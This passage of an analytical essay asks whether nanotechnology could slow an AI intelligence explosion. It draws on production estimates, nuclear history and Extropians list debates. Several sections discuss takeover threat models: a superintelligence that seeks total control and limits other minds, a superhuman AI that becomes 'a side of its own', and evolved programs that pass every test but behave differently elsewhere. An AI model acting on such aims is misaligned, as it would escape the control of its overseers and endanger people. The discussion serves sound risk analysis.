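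The joke is a fair criticism of what Clark was assuming. Hanson was willing to grant a largely self-reproducing factory with atomic precision that could make machine tools and simple computers, but not that the factory would come with the knowledge of how to use them. Clark said he wasn't embarrassed by the comparison with Santa, and added that the same technology was also a doomsday machine. Hibbert told him he had missed the point, because Hanson was objecting to the magic itself, whether its results were good or bad.

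Assumptions more favourable to Clark give a larger figure than Hanson's. If nanotechnology made physical capital free in every industry and left labour costs unchanged, the gain would be about 20% of income, or nearly six years of growth at the rate Hanson used. That is large, but it wouldn't transform the world in a month. The calculation is less reliable for new products, such as machines that repair cells, because it is based only on what people already pay for factories.

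Hanson's calculation is also about growth in the whole economy, which is the wrong measure for a technology meant to slow an intelligence explosion. A government that wants a hundred million surveillance instruments needs only one kind of factory to work well, and 3.5% of national income is a lot of money to spend on one purpose. The calculation is a strong objection to the idea that abundance would make everyone patient within a few years, but it does little to show that a state couldn't equip itself in that time.

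Bostrom estimated D in his 1998 comment on Vinge. He expected progress with nanotechnology but without superintelligence to be very fast by the standards of the day, but he thought the design problems for complex machines and medical instruments would be huge. He presumed that it would take several years before nanotechnology was used to make most things. He also guessed that, given the computers assemblers could build, AI might follow in as little as a few years. If both guesses are right, nanotechnology would be ready to slow an intelligence explosion at about the time it was needed, or a little after.

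On 12 July 2000, Yudkowsky suggested that nanotechnology might arrive gradually, without being fully automatic at first. A group of engineers might have to painstakingly assemble anything more complicated than raw diamond and watch for errors. The first materials would cost thousands or millions of dollars a gram, and the price would then fall tenfold "every year or so". He contrasted this with waking up one morning to find that everything costs a dollar a kilo.

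His path starts at a million dollars a gram and takes nine years to get there. The last column below shows what a buyer could get for a billion dollars a year.

| Years after the start | Price per gram | Price per kilogram | What a billion dollars buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $1 billion | 1 kg |
| 3 | $1,000 | $1 million | 1 tonne |
| 6 | $1 | $1,000 | 1,000 tonnes |
| 9 | a tenth of a cent | $1 | 1 million tonnes |

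This is the same billionfold increase as in the doubling calculation. If spending stays constant, a tenfold fall in price each year means output doubles about every three and a half months, and thirty such doublings take nine years. Starting at a thousand dollars a gram would shorten this by three years. If "or so" meant that each tenfold fall took eighteen months, the nine years would become thirteen and a half.

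Bradbury didn't believe the starting price of millions of dollars a gram. He wrote that neither gold nor the enzymes that biotechnology companies sell cost that much, and that nobody would pay it for a nanocomputer while a roomful of ordinary computers could do the same work. He still expected nanotechnology to enter the economy gradually, because designs would be scarce for a long time. Hanson remarked that this gradual view, though new to the list, was already popular among the nanotechnology people at the National Science Foundation.

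Yudkowsky did not derive his prices, so the nine years are an illustration, not a forecast. Under those prices, different uses of nanotechnology become affordable years apart, which a single arrival date would hide. A gram is enough for about a trillion machines one micron across, so even at the opening price a government could afford a huge number of microscopic instruments if someone had designed them. It could not afford to construct buildings or replace its industry for six years or more. The equipment for spying on rival projects might therefore arrive long before the cheap goods, and Yudkowsky thought that military superiority would come early too.

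### What has happened to molecular manufacturing

The forecasts for N have not come true. Nobody had achieved diamond-like assembly by the end of 2010, and by October 2026 nobody had announced a machine that can build a copy of itself atom by atom.

The most direct attempt was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle led from the early 2000s. They planned first to place carbon atoms on diamond mechanically, then to build complex structures under program control, then to do so with many tools at once, and finally to make a factory that could produce another factory. They hoped to be building with many tools at once by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

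Nearly all of their work was theoretical. In one simulation, a tool carried a pair of carbon atoms down to a diamond surface, let them bond to it, and pulled away. Lowering the tool was easy, but when it withdrew, it took less energy for the pair to come back up with it than to stay on the surface. A germanium-tipped tool failed to leave the atoms behind in four out of five trials, and a silicon-tipped one failed every time. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, but nobody has confirmed this on real diamond.

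Only one team in the collaboration, Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham, did experiments. They began in 2008 and spent ten months on diamond, using a microscope that feels a surface with a very sharp tip, and got a few blurred images. On silicon, an experimenter can restore a damaged tip by pressing it gently into the sample. Diamond is too hard for that, so the group had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. They had more success after changing to silicon, including a tiny mechanical switch that the tip could operate. The collaboration seems to have faded out in the early 2010s.

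Many chemists had never expected assemblers to work. The Foresight Institute collected some of their remarks in a commentary that accused them of attacking a straw man. Richard Smalley called Drexler's vision the silly side of nanotechnology. The Harvard chemist George Whitesides said that nobody could build a self-replicating robot at any size, so the idea of building one on the scale of a nanometre made no sense to him. Whitesides's argument resembles Fabulich's and is a good reason to expect a long wait. But neither it nor the failure of one small, poorly funded programme proves that assemblers are impossible, since living cells contain molecular machines.

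Drexler now sees AI as the way to reach advanced nanotechnology. His *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology* (2024) credits deep learning with breakthroughs in protein engineering that open a path to useful molecular machinery. Proteins fold into precise shapes, and designers who can predict those shapes can in principle use the proteins as parts. The Foresight Institute's post of about 2009 had already predicted that AI would come first, with real AI about a decade away and real nanotechnology a decade after that, though its author claimed only a futurist's intuition.

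AI has meanwhile advanced a long way without assemblers. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, notes that current systems have begun to produce original proofs of long-standing open problems in mathematics, and that researchers at the leading companies have largely stopped writing their own code. He still does not think these systems are close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI able to do the work humans do at a competitive cost.

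So S is still in the future, and the timing condition could in theory still hold. But molecular manufacturing would need an assembler, designs for it and years of deployment, all before AI makes the much smaller amount of progress it still needs. Nanotechnology as Drexler imagined it now looks unlikely to arrive first. Fabulich was too pessimistic about what narrow software could do, but he seems to have been right about which technology would come first.

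### Could robots do what assemblers were supposed to do?

Machines larger than microscopic assemblers can also build more machines. Researchers have recently estimated how fast ordinary factories could multiply if AI and robots replaced all human labour, and they call this rapid growth an industrial explosion. Their estimates bear on the old question about D because they use real production data, which nobody had for assemblers in 2000.

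Binder uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other, such as the ore, electricity and machinery an aluminium smelter uses. The tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each one holds. John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand if it makes everything it needs. All industries have to grow at the same rate, and any output not needed to keep them running goes into more capacity.

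Today this maximum rate has little practical meaning, since nobody can manufacture workers to staff the extra factories. Binder assumes that the economy could manufacture robots to do that work. He finds that output could then double about once a year with 2017 production methods, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. A tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would make little difference, because they are a small share of total output. If people consumed half of the output and reinvested the rest, doubling would take twenty months.

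Three or four yearly doublings would change an industrial economy enormously, because it already has steelworks, power stations and car plants. Yearly doubling is slow compared with the assembler scenarios, and starting from one kilogram it would take thirty years to reach a million tonnes. Hanson argued in 2000 that cheap labour would matter far more than free factories, and Binder's result supports him, because the growth comes from removing the limit on workers.

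Production might still grow quickly even if robots couldn't do a few jobs. Binder estimates that if humans still had to perform one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that task, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers.

The start would be slower because the economy now has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. In Binder's model of the transition, overall production takes several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years.

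*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a more cautious estimate for the earliest stage. It considers what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work while ordinary people still ran the factories. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and production was doubling every six months, but the trend is unreliable because the base was so small. Production of robotic arms, a mature product with half a million made a year, was doubling only about every eight years.

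The first delay would be factory construction, which takes at least six to nine months in China and usually more than two years in the West, although Western manufacturers could convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. The next would be the supply of precision gears, which humanoids need at their joints. Even if robot makers bought the whole world's present supply, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière consider a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible if the gear makers expand aggressively.

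Wars provide the best evidence of how much money and urgency can speed up production. Even with a crash programme in the Second World War, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. In the most comparable cases that Denain and Rivière examined, including tanks, aircraft and the drones of the war in Ukraine, yearly growth factors rose by between 1.4 and 2.2 times. They warn that a robot able to replace human workers might attract far more investment than any of these, and they mostly leave out robots that help to build robots. Even so, these cases make a D of a few weeks hard to believe.

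Much faster growth might come later. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week, and the limits that natural resources might set. Thirty weekly doublings would take about seven months. Davidson and MacAskill divide the industrial explosion into three phases: AI directs human workers, then robots replicate without human labour, and finally atomically precise manufacturing arrives.

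The proposal to use nanotechnology as a brake needs nanotechnology to come first. Fast production might still help if a government could use AGI and robots to build up its equipment before anyone had a superintelligence. But on Binder's figures the first doubling alone would take several years, so there would be enough time only in a soft takeoff. His calculation can't show that there would be enough time, because he assumes that AI does not recursively improve itself to superintelligence while the factories are being built.

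## Could anyone keep control of it for long enough?

Even if assemblers had come first and their owners had quickly turned them into useful equipment, the owners would have had to stay in control for as long as they wanted to hold AI back. In 1999, Yudkowsky estimated how long that might be if the world had to wait until ordinary people could upload. At the rate of progress at the time, he expected nanotechnology in 2015, AI in 2020, the first uploads in 2040 and uploading for the average person in 2060. For 45 years, somebody would have to prevent a war fought with nanotechnology. They would also have to stop him from writing an AI for 40 years and keep dictators from uploading themselves for 20. He said he might believe this was possible once somebody had ended all war and eliminated drug use.

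A slowdown meant only to buy time for safety research could be much shorter. But it would probably still have to last longer than the owner's lead over rivals, so the owner would have to stop them from catching up.

### Sandberg's conditions

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Sandberg asked whether rapid progress could leave one small group in control of everybody else. He thought this would take a dominant technology, and he gave four conditions for one:

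- No other technology can stop it. Sandberg included simple methods such as hiding and infiltration.
- Its owner is far enough ahead to prevent anyone from developing a similar or competing technology.
- The owner can detect attempts to develop one.
- The owner is clearly willing to use the technology to gain dominance, even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally.

An owner of nanotechnology would have to block competing technologies, including AI, as well as other people's assemblers. Sandberg doubted that anyone would gain that much control, which goes beyond a military advantage. He pointed to nuclear weapons, which people had also proposed as a dominant technology. The United States could not enforce worldwide control over their development, and although the nuclear powers later discouraged other countries from getting them, no single power became dominant.

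### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and had the only ones in the world until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. This lead lasted four years, but for most of that time the Americans had very few bombs: about nine in mid-1946, thirteen a year later and fifty the year after that. They stored the bombs unassembled, and a crew of 39 needed two days to put one together.

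The atomic bomb also could not overcome every other weapon. In May 1949, a committee led by Air Force general Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender. It thought the Soviet army could still advance quickly into Western Europe.

The Americans also misjudged how soon their rival would have a bomb. Spies had given Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. In July 1949, American intelligence thought the Soviets would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested their first one the next month, and the Americans found out only when one of their aircraft picked up radioactive dust over the Pacific.

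As for willingness, the American government offered in the 1946 Baruch Plan to give up its bombs to an international system of control once inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first, and the plan failed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept controls, but the American government never adopted the idea.

Yudkowsky thought this restraint had been a mistake. On 1 September 1999 he wrote that suppressing research only does more damage, but that he was fully in favour of suppressing the spread of a dangerous technology once it exists. If Zyvex, a Texas company that hoped to build assemblers, got nanotechnology, he wanted it to conquer the world immediately so that nobody else could have it. He thought somebody should have done the same with nuclear weapons. He argued that if the "good guys" decline to do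 this every time a powerful new weapon appears, a bad guy will sooner or later get the decisive one first.

The stockpile figures make this hard to accept as history. The United States had nine bombs in 1946, too few to conquer the world even if its government had wanted to. Building an arsenal of more than a hundred took up most of its lead, and by then the Soviet Union was about to test a bomb of its own.

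Nuclear history offers a more modest precedent. In the message Yudkowsky was answering, a list member posting as den Otter called suppressing the spread of nuclear weapons "a *great* idea" and described big governments as fairly stable. Eighty years after the first test, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Treaties, inspections and pressure from several powers kept the number low, without any one power dominating the rest. But these measures only slowed the spread, and a single successful AI project might be enough to start an intelligence explosion.

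### Would nanotechnology give its owner a firmer hold?

Assemblers that copy themselves might solve the production problem that the Americans had in 1946. A lead of months could then be enough to build an enormous arsenal. Gubrud wrote in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate, but he expected molecular manufacturing to destabilise a confrontation between roughly equal powers. Each power would feel pressure to start rearming before the other, and once their forces were large and close together, whoever struck first would have an advantage.

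Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects* goes further, with a scenario in which strategists in several countries run war games about molecular manufacturing. They keep finding more ways for the leading power to safely pre-empt all its opponents at once, some without killing anyone. Defences seem possible in principle, but nobody could have them ready in time. If the scenario is realistic, nanotechnology would come much closer to Sandberg's conditions than the atomic bomb did. But it only imagines what strategists might conclude, and doesn't describe the weapons that led them to this conclusion.

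Members of the Extropians list disagreed about how advanced such weapons would have to be. One member argued that technology advances step by step, through trial and error, which makes a sudden global coup unlikely. Hanson shared this intuition and wondered why others didn't. Yudkowsky suggested that they were picturing the technology differently. He wrote that a power could conquer most countries with even crude nanotechnology, if its devices could slip past a country's protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and set off small explosions in exactly the right places.

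Conquering a country is still easier than preventing research everywhere. Sandberg thought the development of nanotechnology would involve plenty of earlier research, competing groups and prototypes. A project that combines many fields needs specialists in all of them, so a small group can't easily get far ahead in every field without hiring so many people that it is no longer small. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely is somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy.

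Yudkowsky partly agreed. He expected a sudden takeover to need at least a small country or a very large corporate laboratory, and more probably a large country. A small laboratory could manage it only if AI had already partly automated design. He thought a breakthrough in a small laboratory would be worse than one in a large country, because more than one great power might then get the technology.

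Brown had distinguished two cases that January. If engineers had automated design well before the first assembler, whoever first put nanotechnology to military use would become the dominant power at once. A lead of a few weeks would leave the second power hopelessly outmatched. But Brown thought the leader would probably hesitate, given the attitudes then common among scientists. A very short arms race and a war would follow, and perhaps only some soldiers and leaders on the winning side would survive. If primitive nanotechnology and automated design arrived together, governments would have time to adjust to the new rules and would be less likely to panic.

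So Brown wanted nanotechnology to develop slowly, whereas Yudkowsky wrote that the faster it progressed, the less he feared it. They disagree largely about whether the leader would act decisively. A fast start helps a leader who is ready to act in the first few weeks, but it is the worst case if the leader spends those weeks deliberating. The American record after 1945 gives some support to Brown's expectation that the leader would hesitate.

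Detection might be harder than it was with nuclear weapons. In another exchange that month, Brown argued that many military tasks need large machines, which are hard to hide. Yudkowsky agreed that blowing up a planet would need them, but not that the early stages of an attack would. He suggested that a few microscopic machines could drift down to the ocean inside a speck of dust, copy themselves, sink to the bottom and build bombs there, rising to the surface when they needed sunlight. Nobody knew how to build such machines, but an owner who wanted to rule them out would have to search the sea floor.

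To use the earlier technology as a brake on AI, its owner would also have to find AI projects. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, pointed out that somebody could at least try to run an AI on home computers linked by encrypted connections. By contrast, brain surgery to raise intelligence needs a hospital, and uploading without nanotechnology needs a laboratory too big to hide. Developers in the 2020s have trained the leading AI systems in large data centres, which are much easier to find than a network of home computers. But this helps an enforcer only while dangerous AI needs that much equipment, and cheap molecular manufacturing would make computers much smaller.

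### Yudkowsky's timetable

In the same message, from 5 August 1999, Yudkowsky wrote that if a company such as Zyvex succeeded, he thought the American government would confiscate the technology. The company could avoid this only by keeping the technology secret until it could fight the government and win. He thought this unlikely because the company would have to develop every application alone and did not seem to have considered the military ones.

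Once the government had the technology, it might conquer the world or keep the technology secret. If another country found out, it might launch a nuclear attack before the United States could use its advantage. Yudkowsky said he wasn't sure what would happen, but he thought it would end in either a dictatorship or a war fought with nanotechnology.

Under a dictatorship, somebody does keep control. The dictator might even be able to hold back AI, though nothing in the scenario gives them a reason to. The confiscation also means that the government would decide how to use nanotechnology, rather than the careful inventors Drexler had hoped would lead. Any plan for responsible people to slow AI with nanotechnology therefore has to account for a government taking it from them.

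Yudkowsky gave dates for what would follow, counted from the first assembler and assuming that no singularity interrupts:

| Time after the first assembler | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Military replicators for attack |
| 6 months | Spaceships |
| 1 year | Active shields against accidental replicators |
| 2 years | A working colony on the Moon |
| 4 years | Uploading |
| 6 years | Uploading as a consumer service |
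| Never | Shields against military replicators |

The later entries reduce his figure of 45 years to about six. The 45-year figure ignored what nanotechnology would do for uploading. Den Otter had objected that a gap of 25 years between the first assembler and the first upload made no sense if assemblers were as powerful as Yudkowsky claimed. Controlling the world for six years is still very difficult, but six years is closer to the lead that people thought possible.

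The early entries are worse news for anyone who wants to use nanotechnology to restrain others. For nine months, the leader can attack with replicators but cannot defend against even an accidental one. How dangerous this is depends on how soon a rival follows. Suppose the rival takes the same three months to get from its own first assembler to a weapon:

| Leader's head start | Only the leader can attack | Both can attack, and the leader has no shields at all |
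|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Months 3 to 4 | Months 4 to 12 |
| 6 months | Months 3 to 9 | Months 9 to 12 |
| 2 years | Months 3 to 27 | Never |

A leader with a one-month head start, roughly what Brown had in mind, would have these weapons a month before its rival. It would then face an armed rival for eight months with no protection. The leader would therefore have a strong reason to destroy the rival's laboratories during that first month, and the rival, knowing this, would have a strong reason to use whatever other weapons it had before the month began. If the rival is a nuclear power that learns of the first assembler on the day it works, it has three months before the leader has any new weapon.

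A two-year head start removes the unprotected period, but the shields the leader gets at the end of the first year work only against accidents. If Yudkowsky is right that shields will never stop military replicators, the leader can't rely on its shields if rivals build such weapons. It has to use threats or force to keep every rival from building them for as long as the control is meant to last. Drexler imagined a careful group protecting the world with a defence already in place. On this timetable, the group would have to act as an armed police force from the third month on.

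Yudkowsky did not show how he arrived at these dates. If everything took ten times as long, the gap would be seven and a half years, but attack would still come before defence. That order is plausible because a weapon has to work only once, in a place its owner chooses, while a shield has to work everywhere against designs its makers have never seen. His "never" is a much stronger claim. In an earlier message he had called active shields "a pipe dream" against military replicators, and he thought fear of retaliation, which had kept the nuclear powers from attacking each other, would fail too. Nanotechnology offered a better chance of winning with a first strike and larger rewards for using it, and its development gave less visible warning. These are reasons to expect someone to attack, but they do not prove that nobody could ever build a defence.

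### Could other people defend themselves?

Den Otter thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating the danger. Nanotechnology, he wrote in the message of 5 August, "is just stupid goo" that tries to take apart anything it touches. Unless a superintelligence controls it, he argued, people can avoid it, trick it or destroy it. For example, if replicators don't eat each other, people could surround a base with inactive ones that look like the enemy's. Molten rock or strong radiation might also stop them. Survivors in a simple bunker in a remote part of Australia would only have to hold out until they had built a spaceship.

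Yudkowsky answered that he was worried about deliberately designed weapons, not mindless goo, and that people always use technologies with military potential. His argument is stronger here, since a weapon's designers can anticipate decoys. But den Otter was mostly arguing that some people would survive, which requires his defences to work in only a few places.

Robert Bradbury gave a more conventional answer on 12 July 2000. Yudkowsky had said that even automated production of raw diamond would give a country superior fighter jets, and that mass-produced nuclear weapons would follow soon after. Bradbury replied that diamond missiles could easily shoot down diamond jets, and that a hostile country would gain a decisive advantage only if it could produce complete weapons much faster than others could develop countermeasures. He added that nuclear weapons would still need uranium or plutonium,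 and asked whether a country could hide its supply from existing inspections and satellites. He put the United States two to ten years ahead of other countries in nanotechnology and biotechnology, and saw no reason for that to change.

Michael Lorrey, another member, answered that most of the newer nuclear powers had got their weapons by signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepting help with peaceful nuclear energy. This was mostly wrong, because India, Pakistan and Israel had never signed. But Iraq had signed, and inspectors discovered the full extent of its secret weapons programme only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. North Korea, also a signatory at the time, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Inspection slows a determined government and sometimes misses what it is doing. Drexler expected assemblers to build mainly with carbon, which every country has,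 so inspection would be weaker still against them.

Bradbury's and den Otter's arguments suggest that nanotechnology is less likely to destroy the world, but also less useful for slowing AI development. If rivals can hide from the leader's machines, trick them or match them with countermeasures, the leader can't force those rivals to stop working on AI. Sandberg also mentions hiding and infiltration. But if Yudkowsky is right that nobody can defend against nanotech weapons, the leader can coerce everyone else until a second power has them.

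A lead as long as Bradbury's would give a government the best chance of using that period. Even then, the government would have to be willing to use force against other people for years, and they would have to be unable to resist. Gubrud warned against taking comfort from the American victory in the Gulf War. Iraq was heavily armed, but its technology was a generation behind and it had no allies, so the war didn't show how the same arsenal would perform against an equal.

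### Should anyone have this much power?

Some members of the list objected to the goal itself. When Yudkowsky proposed that Zyvex conquer the world, a member called Mark, whose employer designed computer chips, replied that what scared him most about the future was the "control freaks" who wanted to take it over to protect themselves from bad guys. He mocked the idea of a "global surveillance utopia" to pass the time until the singularity. He thought people overestimated how fast the danger would arrive, because software was so far behind hardware that nobody would face massively intelligent AIs and swarms of killing machines within days of a breakthrough.

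Yudkowsky replied on 2 September that this was "pretty much the idea", although he would rather have AI without nanotechnology or surveillance. He did not want to rule anyone, except to stop them from using nanotechnology. He argued that ordinary violence has a stable libertarian solution, in which people keep the means to use force and gang up on anyone who uses it first. With nanotechnology, the first attacker might wipe out all the others before they could respond. He concluded that whoever got it first had a responsibility to prevent its spread "by any means necessary", because otherwise it would eventually reach somebody willing to hold the world hostage.

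He then doubted that the first owner could carry out the duty he had given them to conquer the world. He thought full-scale nanotechnology would probably need fairly good AI and a lot of software written in advance, and that the first owner probably would not have them. In that case, he hoped at most that a few people would leave the planet in time and finish a seed AI in orbit.

A few weeks earlier, on 28 July, Max More had argued that total control is neither desirable nor beneficial, "even if it were me who had that total control." He was answering den Otter's claim that any rational superintelligence would try to bring everything under its control, because other powerful minds are competitors. By that reasoning, More wrote, adults should keep children ignorant so that they don't grow up to compete. If Africa became as rich and well educated as Europe, he would see a huge addition to the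 world's ideas, goods and services, not a threat. He thought even very powerful beings should gain from cooperation and exchange.

Den Otter replied on 1 August that this stops being true above a certain level of power. He argued that a mind that can redesign itself can build more computing hardware when it meets an obstacle, and can remove its own need for company. Other minds are then worse than useless to it, because they use resources and might want to harm it, so it will try to limit their number. He thought cooperation was for "the weak and limited", such as humans. Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence would not need peers.

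More's argument looks stronger when applied to a government with nanotechnology, though neither man was discussing that case. A government is not self-sufficient in den Otter's sense, because it depends on scientists, engineers and officials. It would also lose the discoveries of everyone it prevented from working. But even a trading partner that has been valuable for decades can be intolerable if it is about to build something that could kill everybody. More agreed that some uploads or superintelligences might want to wipe us out, and that people should deal with them from a position of strength.

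### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom returned to the subject twenty years later in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), with a general argument for the kind of control that More rejected. He compared inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asked readers to imagine that anyone could have made a nuclear weapon at home from simple materials. He also considered a technology that rewards whichever great power strikes first, which is close to what Gubrud and Yudkowsky feared from nanotechnology.

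Bostrom hypothesizes that continued progress will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, no effective global authority can make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that some would use a destructive technology. His main remedies are very effective preventive policing and effective global governance. In an extreme version of the policing, everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, software would screen the recordings, and officers would look at anything suspicious. He calculated that monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output, assuming $140 per person each year.

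By this argument, if an intelligence explosion is a black ball, a government that could prevent one would have a strong case for doing so, even if it had no wish to rule. The plan also suggests that surveillance good enough to hold back advanced AI may need fairly advanced AI. In 1999, nanotechnology might have supplied the microphones, but its owners would have lacked software to screen the recordings. Without that software, even one watcher for every hundred people would have meant sixty million watchers.

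The economist Bryan Caplan had already argued against this remedy in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He wrote that totalitarian governments have tended to soften when an old leader died or when their elites lost faith, partly because they could see freer countries doing better. Under a world government there would be no freer countries to see, better surveillance would make opposition harder, and longer lives could keep the same leader in power. Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last a thousand years or more. He warned that fear of other catastrophes could make this more likely by persuading people to accept a world government.

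Bostrom acknowledged that global surveillance and governance could help a despot, and he presented the hypothesis as a reason for them that other considerations might outweigh. He and Caplan mainly disagree about which danger is greater, and nobody has good evidence of how likely either one is. Caplan's criticism is especially strong against a temporary brake, because nobody could force a government that had controlled the world for six or twenty years to give up power at the end.

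### Two states racing to superintelligence

If no single owner gains control of nanotechnology, two or more states may have it at once. Yudkowsky thought a free society with nanotechnology would be unstable, because any research laboratory could build military replicators or a computer far more powerful than a human brain. He expected such a society to end quickly in death or a singularity.

Governments might restrict computers built with nanotechnology, but some AI researchers would press for access to them. In March 2000, Yudkowsky hoped to get them to a few AI researchers, including himself, without regulation. If governments did regulate them, he wanted enough influence to obtain four or five licences. A state that licensed these computers to prevent an intelligence explosion would have to refuse people like him, even when they promised to win a war for it.

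Vinge's warning about a hard takeoff during an arms race applies here. He agreed with Sandberg that even a nuclear war would probably have little lasting effect on technical progress, but he counted such a race among the few truly deadly developments, partly because the two states would be spying on each other with better and better technology.

Good surveillance helps a dominant power, which can act on what it finds, but it may be harmful between equals. A state that learns its rival is a week from success, and has no way to stop it, can respond only by skipping its own last week of safety tests. Nanotechnology good enough for spying but not for conquest could therefore make the race more dangerous than if neither state knew of the other's progress.

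The winner might not gain control either. Yudkowsky expected that a superhuman intelligence built by one side in a conflict would very soon become a side of its own.

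## Would it bring superintelligence sooner?

Assemblers might hasten the intelligence explosion that some people hope to use them against. Working assemblers would make better computers than any earlier factory could, and faster computers probably make AI easier to build. Assemblers might also remove practical obstacles that would otherwise slow down a new superintelligence.

### From assemblers to AI

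Bostrom explained how nanotechnology could lead to superintelligence in his 1998 comment on Vinge. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who have a nearly general assembler can easily build hardware more powerful than a human brain.
2. With such hardware, they can grow an AI without first working out how intelligence works. Bostrom mentioned neural networks, which adjust themselves to fit examples, and genetic algorithms, which breed programs by variation and selection. He thought classical AI, in which programmers write the rules by hand, was less likely to succeed.
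3. If the software turns out to be very hard, people can fall back on uploading outstanding human brains.
4. The singularity has to wait only if uploading fails too.

His guess that AI might follow nanotechnology within a few years was about the methods in step 2. The argument has two routes to superintelligence, so a critic has to show that both are slow. Self-Aware Systems (2007), a company interested in self-improving AI, likewise expected whichever technology came first to lead quickly to the other. If nanotechnology came first, it would provide machines fast enough for "brute force" AI.

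How much a faster computer helps depends on how it searches. If it tries every possible program, even a huge speedup achieves little. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of possible programs, so a computer a million times faster can search programs only about 20 bits longer in the same time (2²⁰ is about a million). Evolution and learning make better use of speed because each partial success narrows down where to look next. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argued that more computing power makes general AI easier to design because researchers can search more programs and can settle for a less efficient one, which should be easier to find.

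In *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky (2008) expected somebody to brute-force an unfriendly AI on nanocomputers, "followed in short order by the end of the world." One reader commented that this might take more computing power than anyone could realistically have. That objection is good against blind search but much weaker against methods that learn.

### A sugar cube compared with a brain

Published estimates provide a check on Bostrom's first step. Hans Moravec compared the retina's work with that of similar computer programs, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and got about 10¹⁴ operations a second. Bostrom counted signals instead. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 connections each, and 100 signals a second of about five bits along each connection, which gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second.

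In *Nanosystems*, Drexler calculated that mechanical computers with tiny sliding rods could carry out 10¹⁶ instructions a second for each watt of power. He also described a cooling system that could remove 100,000 watts from a cubic centimetre. A computer the size of a sugar cube could then perform

10¹⁶ × 10⁵ = 10²¹ instructions a second.

Nobody has built such a computer, and 100,000 watts is as much heat as fifty electric kettles produce. The last column of the table therefore assumes the cube can get rid of only 100 watts.

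| Estimate for one brain | Operations a second | Brains the cube could match at 100,000 watts | Brains it could match at 100 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 10 million | 10,000 |
| Bostrom | 10¹⁷ | 10,000 | 10 |
| Minority view at the 1992 workshop | about 10²¹ | 1 | a thousandth |

The bottom row is based on the minority's suspicion that the computers of the time might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. The fastest computers performed roughly 10¹¹ operations a second, so the brain would perform about 10²¹.

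The estimates for the brain differ by a factor of ten million, and an "operation" doesn't mean quite the same thing in each. Bostrom's first step still holds up well if Drexler's computers would work at all. Their owner could make thousands of cubes, so even if the estimate in the bottom row is right, the only effect would be a higher cost.

Comparing the computer with modern AI doesn't require guessing about the brain. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. If one of Drexler's instructions did as much work as one of those operations, a single cube could repeat the training in under six hours, or in under eight months if limited to 100 watts. The cube would still need GPT-4's training data and a program for learning from it.

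### An earlier start or a more sudden one?

Nanocomputers bring forward the first self-improving AI if the software is easy to write. If the software is hard, they instead create what *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) describes as a "computing overhang", in which computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for human-like general intelligence remain out of reach. When somebody finds the algorithms, there is already enough hardware to run the AI very fast or in many copies. The explosion may not start any earlier, but it is more likely to be a hard takeoff.

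In *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky considered how this could affect uploads. If people learn to upload while computers are still slow, the first good uploads might run at a hundredth of human speed and give their owners no special advantage. If nanocomputers already exist, the first ones might run at ten thousand times human speed. They would do about a year of work in an hour, and might use it to reach a hundred thousand times human speed. They would then do more than ten years of work in the next hour.

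He didn't believe this scenario in detail, because he expected AI to come before uploads. But the uploads are equally good in both cases, and only the hardware already available when they arrive differs, so the comparison shows why nanotechnology is a poor way to slow a takeoff.

Yudkowsky also worried that the extra hardware would favour unfriendly AI. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), he argued that more computing power lets people build an AI without understanding as much, but doesn't help them make it friendly.

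He disliked the methods that benefit most from raw computing power. Users of a neural network can't tell how it reaches its decisions. An evolved program may do what people want in every test but behave differently elsewhere. People with nanocomputers could therefore develop AI early using the methods they understood least.

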